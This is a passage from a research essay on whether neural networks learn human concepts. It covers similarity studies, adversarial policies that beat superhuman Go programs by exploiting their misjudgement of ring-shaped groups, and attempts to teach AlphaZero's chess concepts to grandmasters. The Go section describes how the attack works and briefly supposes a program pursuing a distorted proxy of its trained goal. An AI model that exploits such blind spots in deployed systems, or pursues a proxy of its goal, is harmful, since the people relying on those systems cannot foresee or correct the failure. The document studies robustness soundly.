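A standard way to compare concepts is to present three objects and ask which is the odd one out. The THINGS database holds 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. An image model can take the same test without answering in words. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) measures how similar the model's representations of the three pictures are to one another, and counts the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

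Random guessing matches the human answer a third of the time. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates, from how much people disagree with each other, that even an ideal model could match only about 68% of answers. Representations from the language model LLaMA3-70B matched fewer than that.

Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision, which handles both images and text. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they derived 66 underlying dimensions from each model's answers and from people's. Most of the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related", were easy to interpret, and they aligned strongly with the human ones. This is good evidence of broad agreement about everyday objects, but weaker evidence that the models lack other concepts, because the method looks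 for the kind of dimensions people find easy to interpret, and every object in the test already has a common name.

Size alone does not seem to make a network's concepts more human. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 similarity judgements about 128 objects from each of 77 language models. Models further trained to follow instructions were significantly closer to people, while the number of weights had little influence. They cite a similar finding that training data and objectives mattered much more than scale in vision models. Agreement among networks, however, tends to rise with ability. Although ability is not the same as size, this difference is a reason not to assume that networks converging with one another are also converging on human concepts.

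How the question is asked also affects how closely a model matches people. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a language model's judgements about triplets accounted for 80% of the variation in people's triplet judgements. When the same model rated pairs of objects instead, its ratings accounted for only 14%. A high score on one test may therefore overstate how stable the shared concepts are.

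### Agreement about categories, disagreement at their edges

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) directly compared language models' categories with human ones. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as fruit and furniture, from classic psychology experiments, and grouped the items by their representations in more than 40 language models. They scored how well these groups matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was about 0.45 for the representations of isolated words that a network starts from, and about 0.55 at the best later layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

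The models were much worse at matching people's judgments of which members of a category are typical. People rate an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash, for example. Most models' correlation with such ratings was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. However, a score of 0.55 leaves plenty of disagreement about boundaries, and the typicality result they highlight uses the initial word representations, so it may underestimate what the network computes later.

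Networks that draw the boundaries between concepts differently from people would produce results much like these. A network can group most fruit with fruit and most furniture with furniture but disagree with people about squash. The comparison of vision and language models also found broad agreement but differences in detail, which shows that data alone can lead two networks to divide the same things differently. We can learn little about untranslatable concepts from these experiments, because they all start from words, captions or pictures that people chose.

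Odd-one-out tests are especially likely to miss differences at the edges of a concept. Suppose a network's concept of fruit differs from the human one on ten of the 1,854 objects in THINGS. Only about 1.6% of random triplets include any of those ten, so the difference could change at most that share of answers. That is small compared with the disagreement among people, which limits even an ideal model to about 68% accuracy. A better test would choose borderline cases. One of the classic experiments in Shani and colleagues' collection recorded how certain people were that each of 449 items belonged to its category, so researchers already know many borderline cases.

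## What did superhuman Go programs learn in place of a human concept?

Borderline cases show where two concepts differ. Researchers found a class of such cases in the board game Go by training one program to look for another's weaknesses. Go programs far stronger than any human misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, but amateurs can judge them correctly after a short explanation.

### Groups, liberties and rings

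Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour next to each other along the lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and an opponent who fills the last of them captures the whole group and takes it off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is normally permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both, and a stone in either one would have no liberties. When two opposing groups without two eyes are trapped against each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties. The group with more liberties usually survives, so beginners learn to count them early.

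Most large groups branch like a tree, with only one route along the stones from one part to another. A *cyclic group* forms a loop, usually around some of the opponent's stones. Its liberties have the same definition as any other group's, and people count them the same way.

### An adversary that amateurs can beat

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries promising moves and applies the network to the positions they lead to. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, and more visits per move generally mean stronger play. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner.

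In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to the weights. The first adversary won when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it.

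This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end home computers. Yet amateurs beat the adversary, because it plays Go badly in other respects. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

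For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. More search made the adversary win less often but did not remove the vulnerability, probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start so large that a professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone.

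Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win none of these games. The adversary was also planning its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. Human players have since used rings to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. David Wu, who created KataGo, ran test positions through four independently trained programs and found that all of them badly misjudged the rings.

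### Two ways to count liberties

Wu proposed an explanation in 2023. KataGo's network was mainly *convolutional*, which means that in most of its layers each point on the board receives information only from itself and the points around it. Information from further away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. An easy way to count liberties in such a network is to pass a running total along the group. If a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to the west.

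The human concept is the size of a set. For a group G,

liberties(G) = | ⋃ E(s) |, taken over every stone s in G,

where E(s) is the set of empty points next to s. Each empty point counts once, however many stones touch it. The running total that stone s passes to its neighbour t is instead

m(s → t) = e(s) + Σ m(r → s), taken over every neighbour r of s in the group except t,

where e(s) is the number of empty points next to s. Wu's version also subtracts something when one empty point touches the group from several sides. On a tree-shaped group the totals start at the tips of the branches, and each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route. A ring has no tips, so the totals keep circulating and collect the same liberties again.

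For example, suppose 16 black stones form the outline of a 5 × 5 square. Inside, eight white stones surround a single empty point that touches no black stone. White has also filled nearly all the points around the outside, leaving five empty ones, each next to a different black stone, so the black ring has five liberties.

Now suppose the running totals travel in both directions, one stone per step. After 15 steps, the clockwise total reaching a black stone with no liberties of its own includes the liberties of all 15 other stones, so it is five. The anticlockwise total includes the same five, so the sum is ten, twice the true number. After 31 steps, each total has gone round again and the sum is 20.

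If a white stone replaces one corner stone of the ring, which had no liberties beside it, the black stones form an open chain of 15 that still has five liberties. The white stones inside are still shut in, because they touch the new stone only diagonally. But the running totals now begin at the two ends of the chain, so each liberty reaches a given stone from only one side, and the sum settles at five no matter how many steps follow.

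Wu made this kind of edit to positions that KataGo had misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, KataGo no longer made the mistake. It did not seem to matter whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside or were shared with the stones inside. The mistake therefore depended on the loop itself and not on one group surrounding another.

Wang and colleagues found a trace of the same difference inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, where only one position contained a complete ring. The network's internal activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few *channels* (grids of values covering the board) clearly diverged. Retraining KataGo on rings changed the same channels in a similar way. This is good evidence of where the mistake arises, but it doesn't show what those channels count, so in Pierucci and colleagues'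 terms it is designation without interpretation.

### Why learn the worse count?

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was qualitatively right, though the details might be wrong. Part of his reasoning was that training puts very little pressure on a network to learn the correct count. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and a few layers can cover them. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. To count their liberties correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. A program that explores a map without recording where it has been has a similar flaw. It works if the map branches like a tree but fails if the map has loops.

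The two counts are a practical counterpart to "green" and "grue", because the training games barely favour one over the other and which is simpler again depends on the language used to describe them. The set is shorter to define in mathematics, but the running total needs less memory and fewer operations in a network that passes information between neighbours. If Wu is right, the network's concept differs from the human one but is still easy to put into words, since "liberties, counted repeatedly on large rings" is a good first description.

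The error may not concern liberties in the textbook sense. Unlike Leela Zero, KataGo receives information about liberties as input, so it should not have to count them all from scratch. Expert players also care less about the literal number of liberties than about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. A group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if one is an eye and the opponent must prepare before filling the other. Wu expects a network to track something closer to this number of moves, which even experts do not define exactly.

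He later recommended that researchers look at eyes instead. A network might pass partial counts of eyes around a ring in the same way. Miscounting eyes would have worse consequences than miscounting liberties, because a group with many liberties can still die, while one with two or more eyes almost always lives, whatever surrounds it. A network that counted one eye twice would therefore probably rate the ring as completely safe, which matches KataGo's confidence in the games it lost.

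In Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu is more cautious and says that people are not entirely sure of the cause. He describes another rule about eyes that fails on loops. Players usually regard an eye as false, meaning that it will not protect the group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in the two-headed dragon, two eyes that look false keep a looped group alive. This rule would make a network evaluate a living ring as dead, while the adversary relies on the opposite error, in which KataGo evaluates a dying ring as alive. Rings evidently break more than one rule of thumb, and nobody has yet traced the full computation that goes wrong.

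### Retraining on rings

More examples do not seem to have been enough to teach the network the human concept. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, later raising this to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu reported dramatic changes in the network's predictions for many such positions, and the original adversary's win rate fell steadily. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against one of the new networks, its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

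In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) repeated the test after KataGo had trained on rings for much longer. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. It still used rings, but they were longer and larger.

The researchers also alternated between defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it had mostly stopped losing, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, far more than the share its own developers had given to rings. With enough search, the final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary most of the time. But the final adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into that version of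 KataGo.

All the adversaries in this contest used rings, which differed in position, size, and the shape of the stones inside. Human players find these differences subtle and can defend against each version about equally well. The retrained network apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues conclude that strong Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn".

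This kind of retraining may make a network's concept harder to describe, even as the network makes fewer mistakes. Before retraining, "right except on large rings" described KataGo's judgement fairly well. Afterwards, an accurate description would have to include which rings it had learned to judge and which it had not, and the list might be very long. In the interview, Wu points out that many details affect the outcome of a race between groups, including shared liberties, the size of eyes, and fights that involve three or four groups at once. He reports that KataGo now judges most of the formerly difficult ring positions correctly, but expects that it will always fail on some combinations.

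KataGo also has a weakness that does not involve rings. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not take one back, because that would have repeated a position. Wu found that changing the repetition rule made no difference to the network's predictions in these positions, although it reversed the result. The rule hardly ever matters in ordinary games, so this failure also fits his view that networks learn shortcuts where exceptions are rare. More search fixed this mistake more easily than it fixed the mistakes involving rings.

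### Is convolution to blame?

Wu's account relies on information passing between neighbouring points, so a different type of network might avoid the mistake. Wu had already added components to KataGo that combine information from the whole board in a single layer, because a move in one corner may depend on what is happening in another. But a summary of the whole board does not necessarily show which stones belong to the same ring.

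Tseng and colleagues ran a stronger test with a *vision transformer*, a network in which any part of the board can exchange information with any other part within one layer. They trained it from scratch on games against itself. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, the network played at about the level of the strongest professionals with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professional players. With 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of games to an adversary they had adapted to it. Pelrine also beat it with a ring.

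The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. This suggests that the two networks share a weakness. It also rules out the explanation that only convolutional networks misjudge rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have a reason to explore such positions. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would do better.

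The result is weaker evidence against the rest of Wu's account. A transformer doesn't have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, but it could still learn to do so, or learn another way of counting that works on trees and fails on loops. Keeping track of which stones have already been counted takes extra computation in any network, and large rings are just as rare in a transformer's self-play games. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether transformers would do better. The experiment also doesn't show what KataGo's convolutional layers compute, so his proposed mechanism could be right for KataGo even if it is wrong for the transformer.

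The type of network may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 games with rings, this design cut the original adversary's success rate from about 70% to 24%. It also raised accuracy at recognising ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, from 59% to 80%. But resisting the original adversary better is weak evidence of a general solution, because retrained versions of KataGo had also resisted it and then lost to new adversaries.

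### Go programs in 2026

KataGo moved to transformers in summer 2026. The analysis service AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results for rings, and greater strength alone is weak evidence that the new networks handle them better, because the older networks were also superhuman in ordinary play. In the Go Magic interview, Wu calls the problem "still unsolved" at a fundamental level, though adding examples by hand works for most positions.

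In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost the first game of a three-game match against KataGo and won the next two, as the Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. The conditions heavily favoured him. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

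To protect his lead in that game, Shin chose a long opening sequence in one corner that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The newspaper describes accurate defence and a precise endgame but doesn't mention a ring. Shin's victory is therefore evidence about KataGo's strength under these conditions, but not about the missing concept. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win by ordinary means, whereas Pelrine, a strong amateur who knew about rings, could give an earlier KataGo bot nine and still win.

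### Does Go count against natural abstractions?

Liberties in Go would seem to be an easy case for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world favours certain concepts. The rules are simple, the concept is exact, and every game depends on it. In the online discussion that followed the first attack, one critic therefore counted KataGo's failure against the hypothesis. The critic took the hypothesis to mean that learners are drawn to natural concepts rather than to nearby distorted versions, but KataGo appeared to have learned a distorted version that matched the real concept almost everywhere in normal play.

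Another participant drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that KataGo had learned a flawed approximation of a real concept, and that the adversary succeeded by finding the flaws. If so, the existence of a correct concept that people grasp easily would support the hypothesis. Someone else suggested that natural abstractions are real but hard to find. The critic replied that a concept is not natural in the required sense if it is no easier to find than a corrupted version of itself.

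Wu's position may explain why both sides could find support in the same result. He thinks the games contain so little evidence to distinguish two simple concepts that a network learns whichever is slightly easier for it. If he is right, learners converge on simple concepts, but not necessarily on the one people use. The independently trained programs that misjudge rings fit this description, since they agree with one another and disagree with human players. But they also had similar designs and training, so their agreement is less surprising than it would be among very different learners.

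The theorem about natural latents does not settle the dispute, because a liberty count is a poor example of a natural latent. A natural latent must be readable from separate parts of the world, but half of a group shows only the liberties beside that half. Whether the group survives is a better candidate, since its stones live or die together and the fate of any one reveals the fate of the rest. KataGo seems to track survival, but misjudges it when the group forms a ring. The theorem also assumes that two minds make the same predictions, whereas KataGo and a human expert predict different outcomes for the ring.

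KataGo may have a different concept, or it may have the human one and apply it badly, as a doctor can misread an unusual X-ray without having a different concept of a fracture. KataGo's estimate drops when the capture is imminent, so its classification of which groups have died seems to match a human player's once the outcome is plain. Before then, it classifies groups differently. If a concept is a reusable way of grouping cases, that earlier classification is a concept too, and KataGo's version misclassifies rings. The answer therefore depends partly on which level of the network's computation we call the concept.

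On either description, the case seems to be evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which any capable learner will find the human concept from ordinary experience. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth's version, which applies to agents with broad abilities. A Go program uses loops only in Go, whereas people have seen fences, bracelets and circular roads before they see their first ring of stones. That wider experience may explain why people need so few examples, though nobody has tested this by training a Go network on other tasks that involve loops.

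### A familiar goal

KataGo's difficulty with rings doesn't come from having the wrong goal. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) notes that Go has a single reward at the end of the game, for winning or losing. KataGo's designers also made its search favour positions that the network rates as likely wins. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but nothing in its design required it to seek the coin. An investigator listing KataGo's possible goals would put "win the game" at the top.

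Someone who looked only at the moves in the lost games could still mistake KataGo's goal. KataGo helps to build the ring, fails to rescue it, and loses, which would be unlikely for a player that wanted to win and understood the position. The formula for comparing goal hypotheses would count these games as evidence against the goal of winning unless the investigator allowed for mistaken beliefs. KataGo's own estimates remove most of the doubt, because they favoured it to win until shortly before the capture. Without those estimates, an investigator would have to consider every combination of a goal and a possible misunderstanding.

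Strictly speaking, KataGo's search aims for a high estimate from the network, which differs from winning when there are large rings on the board. "Win, but overrate large rings" is a short description of this goal that predicts both the strange games and the ordinary ones, and explains why the estimate collapses once the search can reach the capture. The goal could also be described as "reach positions that the network rates highly", but that description, like "collect whatever activates feature 4,017", predicts nothing without a copy of the network.

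This case bears on goals only if a system comes to aim at a concept of this kind. Suppose a developer rewarded a program for keeping its groups' liberties as numerous as possible, and the training games contained no large rings. If the program came to pursue its own running total instead, its behaviour in training would look exactly as intended. Later it might sacrifice other groups to build rings, where the total grows without any new liberties. "Maximise liberties" would then be the wrong description of its goal. Nobody has run this experiment, and we can't infer from KataGo's behaviour how often training would produce such a goal.

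People were also in an unusually good position to find this mistake, because they had the better concept. A Go player who sees the ring captured can say at once what KataGo overlooked. In Kim's picture of the two regions, a correct understanding of rings belongs to H−M, the region that only humans represent. Even so, KataGo had been widely used for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before their adversary found it. Ordinary games had given people almost no chance to notice it.

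## What did AlphaZero know about chess that grandmasters did not?

Unlike KataGo with its rings, the chess program AlphaZero may have better concepts than people do. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut and colleagues searched its network for concepts that the best human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They released the study in 2023 and published a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

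Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. The match may be worse deeper inside such networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". Failing to find a human concept in a layer doesn't show what the layer contains instead.

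### From a plan to a direction

Like KataGo, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with others it had rejected. If a concept guided the choice, some part of the network's activity should differ consistently between the chosen and rejected continuations.

They represented a concept as a *direction*, which is a list of weights, one for each value in a layer of the network. Let z⁺ₜ be the layer's activity at step t of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of a rejected one. The method looks for the direction v that solves

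minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping this sum small makes most weights zero, so the direction depends on only a few values. (The inequality alone would also allow every weight to be zero, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides.) For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

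Suppose a layer had only three values, (4, 1, 2) after the chosen plan and (4, 3, 1) after a rejected one. The direction (0, 0, 1) separates them, giving 2 for the first and 1 for the second, but so does (0, −1, 0), giving −1 and −3. Schut and colleagues therefore used rejected continuations that branched off at several points, which rules out more of the directions that separate the plans only by accident. Other positions where the same direction separates good plans from bad ones then serve as examples of the concept.

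The researchers looked for advanced ideas by starting from positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker.

### Teachable and new

Most directions found in this way are of little interest, because they represent concepts people already have or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

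The *teachability filter* tests whether another network can learn the concept. As the student, the researchers used the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of the concept's examples improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play would have. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

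The *novelty filter* compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which the activity varied for each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

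A broader comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games had suggested where to look. The *rank* of a set of activity patterns is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce them all. In layer 19, the patterns from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and those from human games had a rank of 7,857. Before the network processed them, the positions had almost equal ranks (728 and 730), so the difference probably doesn't come from greater variety in the raw positions.

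This is reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's games contain patterns missing from human games, but weaker evidence about what grandmasters know. Both sets of games passed through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison measures how that network responds to human play. A grandmaster may also understand an idea that rarely appears in games, perhaps because opponents know how to prevent it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

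All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described any of the concepts to them. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting those they saw twice.

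| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the last score as 44%, which matches 7 out of 16. Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

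### Giving up the queen

One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that involves improving the position of one's pieces while preparing an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which justified the apparently wasted move. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White is better in the resulting position, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its old square.

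In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a modest queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan behind it "not natural".

It isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive aims, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They also found links between this direction and the named concepts of controlling space and recapturing pieces. These component ideas are familiar, but nobody has defined when to combine them.

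The same is true of another AlphaZero concept, which the researchers label roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side, which is the only way to keep an advantage. A player who knew only the label would not know when to abandon an attack.

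Scores did not rise on five concepts, even though an earlier version of AlphaZero had learned all of them. A concept that one network can learn from another may therefore be harder for people to learn. But four puzzles are too few to show that a person cannot learn a concept, and Schut and colleagues mention that overthinking and differences in difficulty may have affected the scores.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

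The result is less certain than it looks from the percentages. One grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra correct answers, and only one person attempted each concept. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because it would be about 0.32 even if the 13 changes were as similar as the published counts allow. With that larger error, the gain would still be 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder check is less favourable. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time.

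A larger problem is that the study had no human comparison group. The researchers had trained the student network on random positions to separate learning a concept from general improvement, but they didn't do the same with the grandmasters. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Suppose a grandmaster sees three plausible moves in each puzzle and always picks the most natural one, which is always wrong. Learning only to reject that move and guess between the other two would raise the score from 0 to 50%. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for elite players, who routinely search for unusual ideas.

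A second group could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves that did not share a concept. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether the players in the AlphaZero study learned particular concepts or a general habit. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a similar design for teaching two basic chess tactics, forks and pins. Some learners saw only the recommended moves, others also received useful explanations, and a third group received placebo explanations.

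"Correct" also meant choosing AlphaZero's move. A move that is strong for AlphaZero may be a poor choice for someone who cannot find the moves that have to follow it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that chess programs' evaluations often have limited practical value for people for this reason. The grandmasters' scores are therefore weak evidence that they would win more games. But agreement with the system is the right measure for investigating its goal, because the investigator wants to predict what it will do, whether or not its choice is wise.

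### Concepts selected because they could be taught

The study doesn't show whether people could learn most machine-only concepts. Schut and colleagues tested people only on concepts that another network had already learned from a small set of examples. They also looked only for sparse directions in the network's activity, so they would have missed any concept stored in a more complicated way. Their procedure would probably have discarded or overlooked any untranslatable concepts AlphaZero has.

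The rejected candidates, 97.6% of the total, were not necessarily unteachable. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the choice of a student that did not already know the concept, so some candidates may have failed for lack of a suitable student. Others may have described only one position. Nobody tried to teach the rejected candidates to people.

The study supports the first step of the four-step argument, that networks use machine-only concepts, although the evidence that these concepts were new to grandmasters is indirect. The grandmasters also seem to have learned the concepts from examples without a definition, as Kuhn's physics students did. But they still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the final puzzles, so they could not yet predict its choices reliably. The concepts also all concerned ways of winning at chess, a goal the grandmasters already understood.

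### Putting a chess program's ideas into words

*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that few researchers have tried to use superhuman chess programs to teach people. Several recent projects instead try to describe a program's choices in words.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had language models write plans based on analysis by the chess program Stockfish. They judged each plan by how well a player performed when following it, including against replies outside the plan's main line. In tests on 100 puzzles with language models as the players, written plans helped, but usually less than the same analysis in a structured data format. Lists of human concepts such as "fork" or "king safety" usually helped very little. Such terms may name the right idea without specifying what to do. Cui and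 colleagues also tested human players and consider written plans promising for them.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, looked for "motifs", short properties that distinguish the positions after a good move from those after a worse one. When they simply asked language models for motifs, the answers often relied on accidental details. One answer, "Black has a pawn on d6", fitted the examples but was also true of similar positions where the advantage had disappeared.

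The improved method has a language model write each motif as a small program, and keeps the motif if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. This raised the best model's score on new chess positions from 0.03 to 0.30. The score is the lowest of three accuracies, measured on good positions, bad positions, and bad positions that closely resemble good ones. A motif that is true of every position scores zero, while tossing a coin for each position would average about 0.35, because a coin is right about half the time in each group. Even the improved motifs therefore fail to capture most of what makes Stockfish's moves better, perhaps because the right descriptions are long or because the language models did not find them.

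Fifteen titled chess players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the improved ones 59.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%). The interval includes 50%, so the players may have had no preference. The experiment didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone learn. Press and Golubev don't claim to recover Stockfish's reasoning, so a good explanation of this kind could still use different concepts from the program's.

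### What Go professionals picked up

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as evidence that human Go players improved after superhuman programs introduced new moves. But the players could have improved by memorising good moves without learning the concepts behind them.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, defined *strategic tension* as the degree to which unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, so that one move can affect several of them. They estimated these connections with KataGo and found that tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, bringing human play closer to that of strong programs. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because stronger players' games have less tension than weaker players' games.

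The timing makes the cause less clear. The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo defeated a top professional, although it was steepest after that match. Cerioli and colleagues point out that earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone had made progress shortly before 2008. The study only observed games, so it cannot separate the influence of programs from other changes in professional Go. Professionals may have learned to leave more of the board unsettled by studying the programs' moves, without anyone defining tension for them. A measure averaged over many games can't show whether they also learned the concepts the programs use to decide when this is safe.

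## Have features with no human meaning been found inside networks?

The AlphaZero study kept only teachable concepts, so it was unlikely to find one that nobody can learn. To find one, researchers need to start from the features inside a network, teachable or not. Pierucci and colleagues give three criteria for such a feature: researchers can identify it reliably, changing it changes what the network does, and descriptions of it are poor or inconsistent. These are close to the criteria set out earlier for a machine-only concept.

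Their own examples are hypothetical. A feature they call the "echoid" would make words far apart in a text more likely to share some detail of spelling. They grant that people could describe it completely, so it would only be unfamiliar. A "latent attractor" would draw the network's activity towards the same internal region after inputs in which no one could find anything in common, so it would be untranslatable. The real candidates come from other research and meet the three criteria to very different degrees.

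### Addition by rotation

The weakest candidate is a small network that adds numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) taught it modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, and they used a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on 30% of the possible sums, which at first it only memorised. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the other sums right, so it had found a rule.

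The rule is to place each number on a circle and add by rotating. The network stores a position as a cosine and a sine, and combines two positions x and y using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

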